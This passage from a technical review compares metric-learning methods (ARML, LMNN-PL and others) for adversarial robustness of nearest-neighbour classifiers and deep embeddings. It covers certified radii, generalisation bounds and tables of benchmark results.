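where $m$ is the eigenvalue. This factor is always below 1, so the artificial same-class pairs are closer together than the real ones and no harder to recognise. The cause is the loss that Chen and colleagues use for different-class pairs, which is the squared distance under $M^{-1}$. Minimising it over $M$ pushes the two points apart in the feature space, but minimising it over the positions of the points brings them together. The method still improved ordinary accuracy. On 4,000 MNIST images, its error was 10.5%, compared with 12.0% for the same loss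 without artificial pairs.

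## Does the penalty enlarge the certified region?

ARML enlarges the certified region on test points, according to exact calculations that Wang and colleagues published in 2020. The region is much larger than under most other learned metrics but, on most data sets, only slightly larger than under Euclidean distance. The evidence for LMNN-PL is weaker. In 2022 Yang and colleagues reported that it had larger average adversarial margins and higher accuracy under attack than LMNN, but on most data sets Euclidean distance gave higher accuracy under attack than LMNN-PL.

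### ARML with one nearest neighbour

Wang and colleagues used six data sets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, the scanned digits of USPS, pen-drawn digits (Pendigits), satellite measurements (Satimage) and DNA sequences (Splice). They compared ARML with Euclidean distance and four learned metrics:

- NCA (neighbourhood components analysis), which maximises a smoothed version of nearest-neighbour accuracy on the training set;
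- LMNN;
- ITML (information-theoretic metric learning), which keeps $M$ close to the identity while meeting constraints on pairs of points;
- LFDA (local Fisher discriminant analysis), a variant of linear discriminant analysis.

They trained each metric on the whole training set and drew 1,000 test points at random. With one neighbour the radii are exact, so the certified robust error is also the error that the best possible attack would cause. On MNIST, the errors in per cent were:

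| Distance | Unaltered images | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean | 3.3 | 11.2 | 27.4 | 78.8 |
| NCA | 2.5 | 14.0 | 45.2 | 97.7 |
| LMNN | 3.2 | 64.1 | 99.9 | 100 |
| ITML | 7.3 | 57.1 | 92.8 | 100 |
| LFDA | 15.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ARML | 2.4 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 75.7 |

At radius 1.0, an attacker can fool the LMNN classifier on 999 of the 1,000 images and the ARML classifier on 222, even though their error rates on unaltered images differ by less than a percentage point.

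Error rates at fixed radii show only indirectly how much larger the region is. Linear interpolation between the published radii gives an estimate of the median radius, the perturbation size that half of the test points can withstand.

| Data set | Euclidean | NCA | LMNN | ARML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1.46 | 1.06 | 0.38 | 1.57 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| USPS | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
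| Splice | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Pendigits | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Satimage | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

ARML's median radius is about four times as large as LMNN's on MNIST and about three times as large on Fashion-MNIST and USPS. It exceeds the median radius for Euclidean distance by about 8% on MNIST, 11% on Fashion-MNIST, 3% on USPS and 1% on Pendigits. The gain over Euclidean distance is large only on Splice.

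On Pendigits, ARML's error is lower than the Euclidean error at every radius, but by only two to eight test points in 1,000. On USPS, it is two percentage points lower at radii 0.5 and 1.0 and identical at 2.0 and 2.5. An error rate near 30%, measured on 1,000 test points, has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If both metrics were tested on the same points, the comparison is somewhat more precise than that, but the Pendigits result is still best treated as a tie. The gap of 5.2 percentage points on MNIST at radius 1.0 is too large to be due to sampling error.

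Wang and colleagues describe ARML as "much more robust than all the other methods" at all radii. This is accurate for LMNN, ITML and LFDA on the image data, but it overstates the advantage over Euclidean distance, which needs no training.

Some of ARML's gain on Splice comes from higher accuracy on unaltered points. The Euclidean classifier gets 32% of these points wrong, and each one counts as an error at every radius. Of the unaltered points that each classifier gets right, 48% withstand every perturbation up to size 0.2 under Euclidean distance, compared with 58% under LMNN, 69% under NCA and 72% under ARML. So ARML also makes correct predictions more stable, though it is only slightly ahead of NCA.

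Gains over Euclidean distance should be small because a Mahalanobis metric can only rotate the boundary between two stored points about their midpoint, and the Euclidean boundary is often already close to the best rotation. ARML also starts with $M$ as the identity matrix, which gives Euclidean distance, so on a data set where training barely changes $M$, the learned metric is about as robust as the Euclidean one. This may explain the near-tie on Pendigits.

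However, staying near the identity is not enough on its own. ITML is also designed to do this, yet its error on MNIST at radius 0.5 is five times the Euclidean error. The strength of the penalty probably matters. Wang and colleagues ran all four competing learners at the default settings of a public software library, and a tuned ITML or LMNN might have been less fragile. They did not tune ARML for each data set either.

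### ARML with eleven neighbours

For a vote among 11 neighbours, Wang and colleagues computed the lower bound of Theorem 1 and ran the Boundary Attack. This attack starts from an input that the classifier gets wrong and moves it towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong. The true error lies between the two results. On MNIST at radius 1.0, they were, in per cent:

| Distance | Error under attack | Certified robust error |
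| --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean | 10.4 | 36.0 |
| NCA | 12.0 | 52.8 |
| LMNN | 33.6 | 100 |
| ARML | 7.7 | 27.6 |

ARML has the lowest figure in both columns, but its true error could still be higher than the Euclidean error, because ARML's could be as high as 27.6% and the Euclidean error as low as 10.4%. On this sample, ARML's true error is definitely lower than LMNN's, because the attack already produces an error of 33.6% for LMNN and no attack could raise ARML's above 27.6%.

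By the same check, ARML is provably more robust than LMNN at all five non-zero radii on MNIST and USPS, at some radii on Fashion-MNIST and Splice, and at none on Pendigits and Satimage. It is provably more robust than Euclidean distance only on Splice, at four of the five radii.

The remaining evidence in ARML's favour is its consistency. Across the six data sets and five non-zero radii, its certified error is lower than that of Euclidean distance in 29 of 30 comparisons and equal in the other. Its error under attack is lower in 28 of 30. One of the two exceptions is negligible, at 81.7% for ARML and 81.6% for Euclidean distance on Satimage at radius 0.6. The other is USPS at radius 2.5, where the error under attack is 78.5% for ARML and 75.1% for Euclidean distance. The certificates can't show which classifier is more robust there, because they leave 99.7% of points uncertified for ARML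 and 100% for Euclidean distance.

NCA also beats ARML in one case, Splice at radius 0.1, where its certified error is 20.9% against ARML's 22.1% and its error under attack is 17.3% against 19.6%. At radius 0.2, ARML has the lower certified error, 34.5% against 41.5%.

The 11-neighbour certificate is loose even without a perturbation. ARML misclassifies 13.4% of unaltered Fashion-MNIST images, but its certified robust error at radius zero is 15.2%. The bound therefore cannot certify any positive radius for some correctly classified images. One likely cause is that it counts all wrong-class neighbours as votes for a single rival class, although Fashion-MNIST has ten classes.

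### Average margins under the perturbation loss

Yang and colleagues report the adversarial margin, averaged over triplets, for their three high-dimensional data sets. Compared with LMNN, the perturbation loss raised this average by 46% on MNIST (from 0.153 to 0.224), by 14% on the spoken-letter recordings in Isolet (from 0.110 to 0.125), and by 46% on APS Failure, a large collection of readings from truck components (from 0.177 to 0.258). They did not compute certified errors on test points.

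The increases look smaller beside the other methods in the same paper, some of which appear only in its appendix:

| Distance | MNIST | Isolet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean | 0.209 | 0.101 |
| LMNN | 0.153 | 0.110 |
| LMNN-PL | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| Triplet loss with identity-seeking regulariser | 0.223 | 0.133 |
| Triplet loss with low-rank regulariser | 0.222 | 0.151 |
| Low-rank regulariser and perturbation loss | 0.226 | 0.156 |

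On MNIST, most of the increase makes up for what LMNN had lost relative to Euclidean distance, and LMNN-PL ends 7% above the Euclidean margin. The two regularisers reach nearly the same margin as LMNN-PL without any term for adversarial points. On Isolet, LMNN-PL is 24% above Euclidean distance, but both regularisers give still larger margins. Adding the perturbation loss to the low-rank regulariser increases the margin by another 2% on MNIST and 3% on Isolet. The loss therefore enlarges the margin it targets, mostly where the metric was already fragile.

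LMNN looks much less fragile here than in Wang and colleagues' tests. Its average margin on MNIST is about three quarters of the Euclidean one, whereas its median radius in their tests was only about a quarter of the Euclidean radius. The measures differ, and the two groups used different software and settings. Preprocessing may also explain part of the difference, because Yang and colleagues first ran principal component analysis, which dropped the directions in which the images vary least. Those are the directions that LMNN can stretch without increasing its loss much.

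An average margin also omits the margins of individual points, which a certificate needs. Suppose every point has a margin of 0.2 under one metric. Under a second metric, half the points have a margin of 0.4 and the other half have almost none. Both averages are about 0.2, but an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can't change any labels under the first metric and can change half of them under the second. The certified robust error would differ between the two metrics, but the average margin isn't enough to compute it.

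In the 2020 preprint, Yang and colleagues plotted the distribution of adversarial margins on Australian, a data set of credit applications, before and after adding the loss. Among the training points with margins near zero under LMNN, nearly half had a larger margin afterwards, and the rest did not improve. That lack of improvement is consistent with the shape of the loss, which pushes only weakly on very small margins.

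These averages are not certified radii either, because each margin is exact only for its own triplet. They were also measured on the training triplets, whereas a user needs to know about new inputs.

### Accuracy under a chosen perturbation

The 2022 paper adds a test that the preprint lacked. Yang and colleagues adversarially perturbed the test points of 13 smaller data sets and measured the accuracy of a 3-nearest-neighbour classifier. For each test point, they found the nearest same-class point $x_j$ and the nearest impostor $x_l$ under the learned distance, and moved the test point by 0.2 in the direction $M(x_l-x_j)$. The inputs have unit length after preprocessing, so the step is a fifth of the input's length.

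LMNN-PL scored higher than LMNN on 12 of the 13 data sets. Some of the gains were large. On WDBC, a set of breast tumour measurements, accuracy under attack was 59.3% with LMNN and 90.4% with LMNN-PL. The exception was Credit, where LMNN led by 0.2 points.

Plain Euclidean distance, however, beat LMNN-PL on 10 of the 13. In six of the 13 comparisons the two differ by less than a percentage point, which is too little to count as a win for either. The other seven are below, with accuracy in per cent:

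| Data set | Euclidean | LMNN | Identity-seeking regulariser | LMNN-PL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonar | 71.8 | 42.4 | 64.1 | 56.0 |
| Segment | 76.1 | 56.8 | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| WDBC | 93.6 | 59.3 | 91.1 | 90.4 |
| Iris | 78.7 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 76.8 |
| Wine | 90.3 | 84.1 | 90.1 | 88.4 |
| Australian | 79.1 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 81.8 |
| Voting | 90.9 | 89.5 | 91.1 | 92.7 |

Euclidean distance beats LMNN-PL by more than a point on five data sets and trails it by more than a point on two. Over all 13, the average score is 78.3 for Euclidean distance, 76.9 for the identity-seeking regulariser, 76.0 for LMNN-PL and 68.9 for LMNN. Two of the 13 scores are geometric means over the classes instead of plain accuracy, because those data sets are very unbalanced. Adding the perturbation loss to LMNN thus closed about three quarters of the gap between its average and that of Euclidean distance.

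The identity-seeking regulariser beat LMNN-PL on seven data sets, tied on two and lost on four. Yang and colleagues find its robustness unsurprising, since it pulls the metric towards the Euclidean distance. LMNN suffers most on data sets with few examples per feature, such as Sonar, which has 208 examples and 60 features.

The perturbation loss also helped the other two methods that Yang and colleagues added it to. Sparse compositional metric learning improved on all 13 data sets, though from a low base. On Sonar it rose from 28.2% to 40.2%, still worse than guessing between the two classes. ProxyNCA++ improved on nine data sets.

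This attack is not an exact search, so the figures are empirical and do not certify robustness. It aims at the boundary between one same-class point and one impostor, but a 3-nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction changes only when two impostors are among the three nearest points. The nearest impostor also may not be the easiest to reach. In the earlier example with two same-class points and two impostors, this attack would need a step of 1.00 to fool a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, although a step of 0.89 in another direction is enough.

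A better attack would lower the accuracy of every method and could change their ranking. LMNN-PL trains on single-triplet margins, and the attack moves along a single-triplet direction, so the test may make LMNN-PL look more robust than it is. An exact search would also include impostors outside the ten fixed before training.

ARML matched or beat Euclidean distance in nearly every comparison, while LMNN-PL mostly did not. These results are not enough to conclude that ARML is the better method, because the two sets of experiments used different data sets, input scaling, numbers of neighbours and attacks. ARML's training could still give it an advantage, since it has no LMNN terms that reward a fragile metric and no target chosen for accuracy on unperturbed data.

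### Why the noise tests say less

Most of the robustness tests of LMNN-PL use Gaussian noise. Yang and colleagues added noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels, which makes the noise a little over half as long as the input. LMNN-PL beat LMNN on 12 of the 13 smaller data sets, as it did under attack. It beat Euclidean distance on seven and lost to it on six.

The same classifiers give very different results under noise and under attack. On Sonar, LMNN classified 86.7% of unaltered points correctly, 83.6% of noisy ones and 42.4% of attacked ones, even though the noise moved points more than twice as far as the attack did. On WDBC, its accuracy was 97.0%, 91.7% and 59.3%, respectively. On Sonar, a test with noise alone would have made LMNN look nearly as robust as Euclidean distance.

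The high-dimensional data show the same thing. On MNIST, the stronger noise had an average length of 0.294, more than LMNN-PL's average adversarial margin of 0.224, yet accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 90.8%. The drop was small because, in 141 or more dimensions, the part of such noise that points towards a boundary is typically 0.025 or less.

Yang and colleagues point out that LMNN-PL keeps its advantage when the average noise is shorter than the average margin, and they take this as evidence that the margin contributes to robustness. This evidence is weak because hardly any method loses accuracy at that noise level. On MNIST, LMNN lost only about half a point. Under the stronger noise, LMNN outscored LMNN-PL on one dataset, APS Failure, by 75.7 to 74.1.

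### What later work adds

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of ARML or LMNN-PL, or a direct comparison of the two. The 2022 paper on LMNN-PL cites the 2019 work of Wang and colleagues on Euclidean distance but does not cite ARML.

*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) shows how to compute the smallest adversarial perturbation exactly for nearest-prototype classifiers, and gives lower bounds on its size that take less computation. It reported the best deterministic ℓ2 certification on MNIST at the time. It also obtained certificates for perturbations measured by LPIPS, a distance designed to match human judgements of image similarity. These results support certification for distance-based classifiers in general, but the paper does not test a penalty on the adversarial margins of triplets.

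Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella (2024) verified k-nearest-neighbour classifiers by abstract interpretation, a technique that follows a whole set of inputs through a computation at once. Such a verifier checks a classifier after training and does not learn a more robust metric. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* defends deep networks by training several of them together on attacked inputs, but it does not aim to prove a radius.

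The newest metric learner with both a robustness term and a stability theorem is Touza's, from November 2026. Touza tested it on 13 data sets with only Gaussian noise and did not compare it with ARML or LMNN-PL. With noise of half a standard deviation per feature, Touza's learner lost 5.8 points of accuracy on average, compared with 3.8 for Euclidean distance and 4.1 for LMNN. The metric based on the inverse covariance matrix lost the most, 14.3 points. That metric applies the most stretch to the directions in which the data vary least, so the result fits the earlier explanation for LMNN's fragility.

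Touza's conclusion recommends a single set of feature weights for noisy data instead of weights that vary from place to place. The averages don't really support this, because the method with fixed weights lost 6.4 points and ended at 81.6%, slightly below the local metric's 81.9%.

Touza also trained the method without its robustness term on 11 of the data sets. Removing the term lowered accuracy under noise from 81.7% to 81.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered data by 0.7 points, so the term did not reduce the drop in accuracy caused by noise. This is unsurprising, because the term measures its margin in the feature space.

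The stability theorem does give a certified radius, but a tiny one. The radius is $(d_{\mathrm{miss}}-d_{\mathrm{hit}})/2\kappa$, and Touza's formula for $\kappa$ implies that, for any data set,

$$\kappa\ \ge\ \frac{2Be^{B}}{\sqrt{\eta}},$$

where $B$ is the largest logarithm that a feature weight may have, and $\eta$ is a small constant added to every weight. With the published settings, $B=3$ and $\eta=0.01$, the right-hand side is about 1,205. A gap of one unit between the two distances therefore certifies a radius of at most 0.0004 standard deviations. The theorem is correct, but the noise in Touza's own tests was more than a thousand times larger in each feature.

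## Does a larger adversarial margin also improve ordinary accuracy?

Yang and colleagues argue that a larger adversarial margin also improves accuracy on unaltered test points. They reason that a test point resembles a perturbed copy of a training point, so a metric that tolerates perturbations should label new points well. They support this with a theorem and accuracy measurements. The theorem's bound is too large to be informative about real data, and its printed proof has two gaps. The measurements show a small gain in accuracy.

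### Algorithmic robustness

The theorem builds on a framework that Xu and Mannor (2010) introduced in *Robustness and Generalization*. They divide the space of labelled examples into $C$ cells, fixed before training. A learning algorithm is robust in their sense if its loss on a training example differs by at most $\epsilon$ from its loss on any other example in the same cell. With $n$ independent training examples and a loss between 0 and $B$, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

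$$|\text{expected loss}-\text{training loss}|\ \le\ \epsilon+B\sqrt{\frac{2C\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

In each cell, the loss on new examples differs from the loss on training examples by at most $\epsilon$. The square root covers a second error, since the share of training examples in a cell may not match the cell's true probability. This error grows with the number of cells.

Suppose every training point is at least $\gamma$ from the classification boundary. In a cell less than $\gamma$ wide, every example gets the same prediction as any training point there, so $\epsilon$ is zero for a loss that counts mistakes. A larger $\gamma$ allows wider cells, so fewer are needed and the bound is smaller. If only some training points have the margin, a relaxed version called pseudo-robustness allows a loss difference of up to $B$ for each of the others.

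*Robustness and Generalization for Metric Learning* (Bellet and Habrard, 2012) extends the framework to losses on pairs and triplets. The original theorem does not apply directly to triplets built from the same $n$ points, because they are not independent. The paper's definition compares a training triplet with every triplet whose three members lie in the same three cells. All three points may therefore move within their cells, and the square-root term gains a factor of 3.

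Yang and colleagues apply this result to LMNN-PL. Let $q$ be the number of triplets with an adversarial margin above $\tau$, divided by $n^3$. For $|Y|$ classes and $p$ features, their bound on the gap between expected and training loss is

$$q+B(1-q)+3B\sqrt{\frac{2C\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C=|Y|\Big(1+\frac2\tau\Big)^{p}.$$

Raising $\tau$ reduces the number of cells, but it also reduces $q$ because fewer triplets reach the target. Yang and colleagues expect a net benefit for data with many features and well-separated classes.

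### The bound in numbers

Their Australian data set has 2 classes, 14 features and 483 training points. With $\tau=0.2$, the formula gives $2\times11^{14}$ cells, or about 760 trillion. The square-root term, including its factor of 3, is then about 4.4 million before multiplying by $B$. Reducing it to 1 would take almost $10^{16}$ training points.

Doubling $\tau$ to 0.4 divides the term by 70, the large benefit that Yang and colleagues have in mind, but the term is still 64,000. The exponent $p$ is responsible for both the large improvement and the enormous bound. Even at $\tau=2$, the greatest possible distance between two unit-length inputs, the formula gives 29.

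Unlimited data would not make the bound informative either. Since $B$ is greater than 1, the term $q+B(1-q)$ is never below 1. The loss here is LMNN's hinge, which is at least 1 for a violated triplet, so the bound could hold even if every new triplet were violated. A loss that counts violated triplets would avoid this problem, because $\epsilon$ could then be zero, as in Xu and Mannor's margin example.

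Bellet and Habrard acknowledge that their bounds are loose. They recommend using the bounds to show that a method's training loss approaches its expected loss as data accumulate, not to estimate the loss itself.

*Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2022) greatly reduced the dependence on $C$. Its bound for losses on single examples replaces $C$ with the number of cells that contain training points, and $C$ remains only inside a logarithm. If each of the 483 points had its own cell, the term would be about 91 times the largest loss, at 95% confidence. Even if each class filled just one cell, it would be 1.3 times the largest loss. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that this improvement did not change the role of $\epsilon$.

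*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) obtains informative bounds from a partition into cells. It replaces the robustness term with a measure of how the data spread over the cells, so a larger margin does not tighten its bounds.

### Two gaps in the printed proof

Yang and colleagues observe in their proof that $x_i$ can move by up to $\tau$ without violating the triplet, and conclude that the loss changes by at most 1. But the definition lets $x_j$ and $x_l$ move as well. In the running example, $x_i=(0,0)$, $x_j=(0,-1)$ and $x_l=(0.2,2)$, with an adversarial margin of 0.506 under Euclidean distance. Moving $x_i$ up by 0.4 and the other two points down by 0.4 makes the squared distance from $x_i$ 3.24 to $x_j$ and only 1.48 to $x_l$. This violates the triplet and raises its loss from 0 to 2.76.

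A large adversarial margin puts no limit on the effect of moving the other points. In the earlier variant with a third feature that the metric stretches by a factor of 100, the adversarial margin is still 0.506. But moving $x_j$ along that feature changes only one of the two squared distances, and a step of 0.018 is enough to violate the triplet.

The other gap is that the cells are too large. Yang and colleagues cover the inputs with balls of radius $\tau$, but two points in such a ball can be $2\tau$ apart. Xu and Mannor, and later Bellet and Habrard, avoid this by using balls of half the radius. Halving the radius raises the square-root term for the Australian data from 4.4 million to about 410 million.

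Both gaps can be closed with a stricter condition. If $D_l$ and $D_j$ are the learned distances from $x_i$ to $x_l$ and $x_j$, and $\|L\|$ is the largest factor by which the metric stretches a difference, a triplet survives any movement of its three points by up to $\tau$ when

$$D_l-D_j>4\,\|L\|\,\tau .$$

A theorem that counted these triplets would be sound, but the bound would still be far too large to use.

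A larger adversarial margin can still improve ordinary accuracy in a limited way. If a classifier predicts the correct class throughout a ball around a training point, it correctly labels any test point of the same class inside that ball. How much this helps depends on how many test points fall inside such balls, which the adversarial margin alone does not determine.

Good accuracy on new data does not require adversarial robustness. Xu and Mannor prove that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust", but weak robustness concerns the average loss over typical samples and involves no attacker. On MNIST, for example, the LMNN classifier labels new images accurately, but an attacker can fool it on nearly all of them.

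### Accuracy on unaltered data

LMNN-PL was more accurate than LMNN on 12 of the 13 smaller data sets. The average gain was 0.4 percentage points, and the only gain above one point was on Sonar (87.8% against 86.7%). On the 12 data sets with repeated random splits, every difference was smaller than the standard deviation across the splits.

Twelve gains out of 13 would still be unlikely if the loss had no effect, but some of the improvement may come from tuning. Yang and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for LMNN-PL and nine values of LMNN's one tuned setting, so LMNN-PL had more chances to fit each data set.

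Adding the perturbation loss matched or improved the accuracy of sparse compositional metric learning on nine of the 13 data sets, and that of ProxyNCA++ on seven. Yang and colleagues suggest that ProxyNCA++ benefits less because a few proxies per class already give a smooth boundary that is less likely to overfit. This fits the view that the loss acts as a regulariser.

Across different methods, a larger margin does not reliably go with higher accuracy. The results for spoken letters (Isolet) and MNIST were:

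| Distance | Isolet margin | Isolet accuracy (%) | MNIST margin | MNIST accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean | 0.101 | 84.16 | 0.209 | 88.70 |
| Sparse compositional | 0.068 | 90.73 | 0.122 | 88.95 |
| LMNN | 0.110 | 90.14 | 0.153 | 90.55 |
| LMNN-PL | 0.125 | 91.08 | 0.224 | 91.15 |
| Low-rank regulariser | 0.151 | 91.05 | 0.222 | 91.65 |

On MNIST, Euclidean distance has a much larger margin than LMNN but is almost two points less accurate. On Isolet, the sparse method has the smallest margin but is 6.6 points more accurate than Euclidean distance. However, adding the perturbation loss to LMNN, the sparse method or the low-rank regulariser increased both margin and accuracy on both data sets. The accuracy gains were small. For LMNN on MNIST, 12 more of the 2,000 test images were classified correctly.

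Wang and colleagues report that ARML has the lowest 1-nearest-neighbour error on unaltered data on four of their six data sets. It ties with NCA on one of these, Splice, and leads by one or two test points in 1,000 on the other three. Its error is lower than that of Euclidean distance on all six. With 11 neighbours, ARML is best only on USPS, and NCA's error is lower than ARML's by 2.5 percentage points on Splice and 1.3 on Fashion-MNIST.

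### When robustness costs accuracy

Making a neural network more robust usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists this loss among the most important flaws of adversarial training, the standard defence, which trains the network on inputs that an attack has already perturbed. Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off for randomised smoothing, which takes the most common prediction over many noisy copies of an input.

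*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reviews the explanations. In one, Ilyas and co-authors argue that some features predict the label well but change under small perturbations, so using them raises accuracy but lowers robustness. The first feature in the running example is one of these, since the two classes differ in it by only 0.2.

Metric learning can show the same trade-off. On Fashion-MNIST with one neighbour, NCA has a lower error than ARML on unaltered images (11.6% against 12.7%) but a higher error at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 (53.8% against 34.8%). On the 13 smaller data sets, LMNN-PL is on average 1.0 point more accurate than Euclidean distance without an attack, but 2.3 points less accurate under attack.

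Whether a trade-off is unavoidable depends on how far apart the classes are. Suppose one class makes up 70% of examples, all at position 0 on a line, and another class makes up the other 30%, all at position 1.

- If an attacker can move each point by 0.4, a boundary at 0.5 classifies every point correctly before and after the attack.
- If the attacker can move points by 0.7, no rule can protect both classes. A boundary at 0.8 still classifies all unaltered points correctly and protects the larger class.
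- If the attacker can move points by 1.2, protecting the larger class means giving up the smaller one, so accuracy on unaltered data falls to 70%.

If points of different classes are always more than $2r$ apart, the balls of radius $r$ around them do not overlap, so some classifier is correct on every point and on every perturbation of size up to $r$. *Robust Alignment* cites evidence that common image data sets meet this condition at the usual perturbation sizes, and attributes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to current training methods.

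A finite training set may not produce such a classifier, even if one exists. The Lipschitz bound guarantees that a Euclidean 1-nearest-neighbour prediction will not change under perturbations up to size $r$ if the nearest impostor is more than $2r$ farther from the test point than the nearest same-class point is. Separation between the classes keeps the impostor at a distance, but the training set must also contain a same-class point close enough to the test point.

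*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies the case where the classes overlap. Tsipras and co-authors, and separately Nakkiran, had constructed problems in which no linear classifier is both accurate and robust. Morris and colleagues allow any decision region. They compare the region most robust to perturbations of size up to $\varepsilon$ with the region of the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on unaltered data. Under regularity conditions on the data, the robust region's boundary is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ from the Bayes boundary if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if it has corners.

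For a finite sample, the guarantee requires the number of points to grow like $\varepsilon^{-Cp}$, where $p$ is the number of features and $C$ here is a constant between 1.5 and 3. With 14 features and $\varepsilon=0.2$, this means about 500 trillion points even at the lower end, ignoring constant factors. Fewer points may be enough, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a data set of 483 points.

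### Why τ may end up too small

Tuning $\tau$ for accuracy on unperturbed data can leave it smaller than the perturbations an attacker can make. Suppose tuning gives $\tau=0.1$ and the attacker's limit is 0.2. A triplet with an adversarial margin of 0.15 then contributes nothing to the perturbation loss, although the attacker can violate it. Setting $\tau$ above 0.15 would penalise that triplet, but might reduce ordinary accuracy.

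On the Australian data, LMNN-PL's advantage shrank when the noise was almost as large as the input, which Yang and colleagues attribute to this choice of $\tau$. Under their single-triplet attack, however, it remained the most accurate of the LMNN-based methods at every perturbation size up to 0.7. A user who knows which perturbation size matters could choose $\tau$ by accuracy on validation points perturbed by that amount, and check how much this choice reduces accuracy on unaltered points.

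## Do deep embeddings show the same gap, and does adversarial training close it?

Deep embeddings show the same gap, even more clearly than Mahalanobis metrics do. Imperceptible changes to images can cut the retrieval accuracy of a network trained with a metric-learning loss from 50–90% to almost zero. Adversarial training recovers some of this accuracy but usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. These measurements all come from attacks, because the exact calculation for nearest neighbours does not work for networks.

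### Estimating the distance to the boundary

Under a Mahalanobis distance, the boundary between $x_j$ and $x_l$ is flat, which is why the adversarial margin $\rho$ has a formula. A network $\varphi$ bends the space, so the boundary curves. The distance margin at an input $x$ is now

$$f(x)=\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_l)\|_2^2-\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_j)\|_2^2 ,$$

and no formula gives the nearest input at which $f$ is zero.

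One way to approximate the distance is to pretend that the boundary is flat. Near $x_i$, a smooth network behaves almost like a linear map $L_i$, the matrix of its partial derivatives at that point. Extending the slope of $f$ at $x_i$ in a straight line until it reaches zero gives the estimate

$$\hat\rho=\frac{f(x_i)}{2\,\|L_i^\top(\varphi(x_l)-\varphi(x_j))\|_2}.$$

If $\varphi$ is linear, $L_i$ is the same matrix $L$ everywhere, and the estimate is the exact formula for $\rho$. In 2018, Elsayed and co-authors trained ordinary classifiers using the equivalent estimate. They divided the gap between two class scores by the length of the gap's gradient, and penalised values below a target.

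The estimate can be too large or too small because it uses only the slope at $x_i$. In the earlier one-dimensional example, $\varphi$ is 0 for negative inputs and climbs to 1 between 0 and 0.001. At $x_i=-0.001$ the map is flat, so the estimated distance is infinite, but the boundary is only 0.0015 away. If $\varphi$ instead climbs from 0 at $x_i=0$ with a slope of 100, levels off at 0.4, and does not rise again until the input reaches 0.9, the estimate is 0.005 but the true distance is more than 0.9.

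The other approach is to search for the nearest boundary point $x_i^*$ with an attack. Let $\theta$ be one of the network's weights. As it changes, the adversarial margin changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial f(x_i^*)/\partial\theta}{\|\nabla_x f(x_i^*)\|_2}.$$

The denominator is positive, so any small change of weights that raises $f$ at the fixed point $x_i^*$ also pushes the boundary away from $x_i$. Training on $x_i^*$ therefore enlarges the margin. Ding and co-authors used this result for classifiers in 2020 and called the method max-margin adversarial (MMA) training. For correctly classified points, their loss is a hinge that reaches zero at a maximum margin, which plays much the same role as the target $\tau$ in LMNN-PL. The loss falls linearly as the margin grows, so unlike the perturbation loss, it does not underweight the smallest margins. Misclassified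 points get the ordinary classification loss. The method's weakness is that its attack can miss the nearest boundary point and so overestimate the margin.

Standard adversarial training fits the model to the most harmful input within a fixed perturbation size, without searching for the boundary. Work on deep embeddings has mostly used this simpler scheme.

### How far retrieval accuracy falls

The usual measure is recall at 1 (R@1), the share of test images whose nearest neighbour has the right label. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a network with the triplet loss, using unit-length embeddings and a margin of 0.2. They tested it on images of bird species, car models and eBay products absent from the training set. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, Xiaopeng Ke used a proxy loss and tested on images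 of birds, cars and clothing.

The newest figures come from *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026). They attacked SuperVLAD and BoQ, two models that locate a photograph by retrieving the most similar image from a database of known places. Both build on DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, and their developers trained them with a metric-learning loss.

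| Model | Test images | Largest change per pixel value | R@1, unaltered (%) | R@1, attacked (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triplet loss (Panum and colleagues) | Birds | 0.01 | 59.3 | 4.0 |
| | Cars | 0.01 | 74.0 | 0.7 |
| | Products | 0.01 | 69.6 | 0.2 |
| Proxy loss (Ke) | Birds | 8/255 | 53.3 | 7.2 |
| | Cars | 8/255 | 51.4 | 5.5 |
| | Clothing | 8/255 | 61.0 | 16.3 |
| SuperVLAD (Kira and colleagues) | Places, mean of four sets | 1/255 | 84.2 | 0.0 |
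| BoQ (Kira and colleagues) | Places, mean of four sets | 1/255 | 87.9 | at most 0.2 |

We can't rank the losses from this table, because the networks and attacks differ between rows. Ke allowed changes about three times as large as Panum and colleagues did, yet more of the matches stayed correct, which suggests that Ke's attack was weaker. The place-recognition models are the most accurate in the table before an attack, but they lose all of their accuracy at the smallest perturbation.

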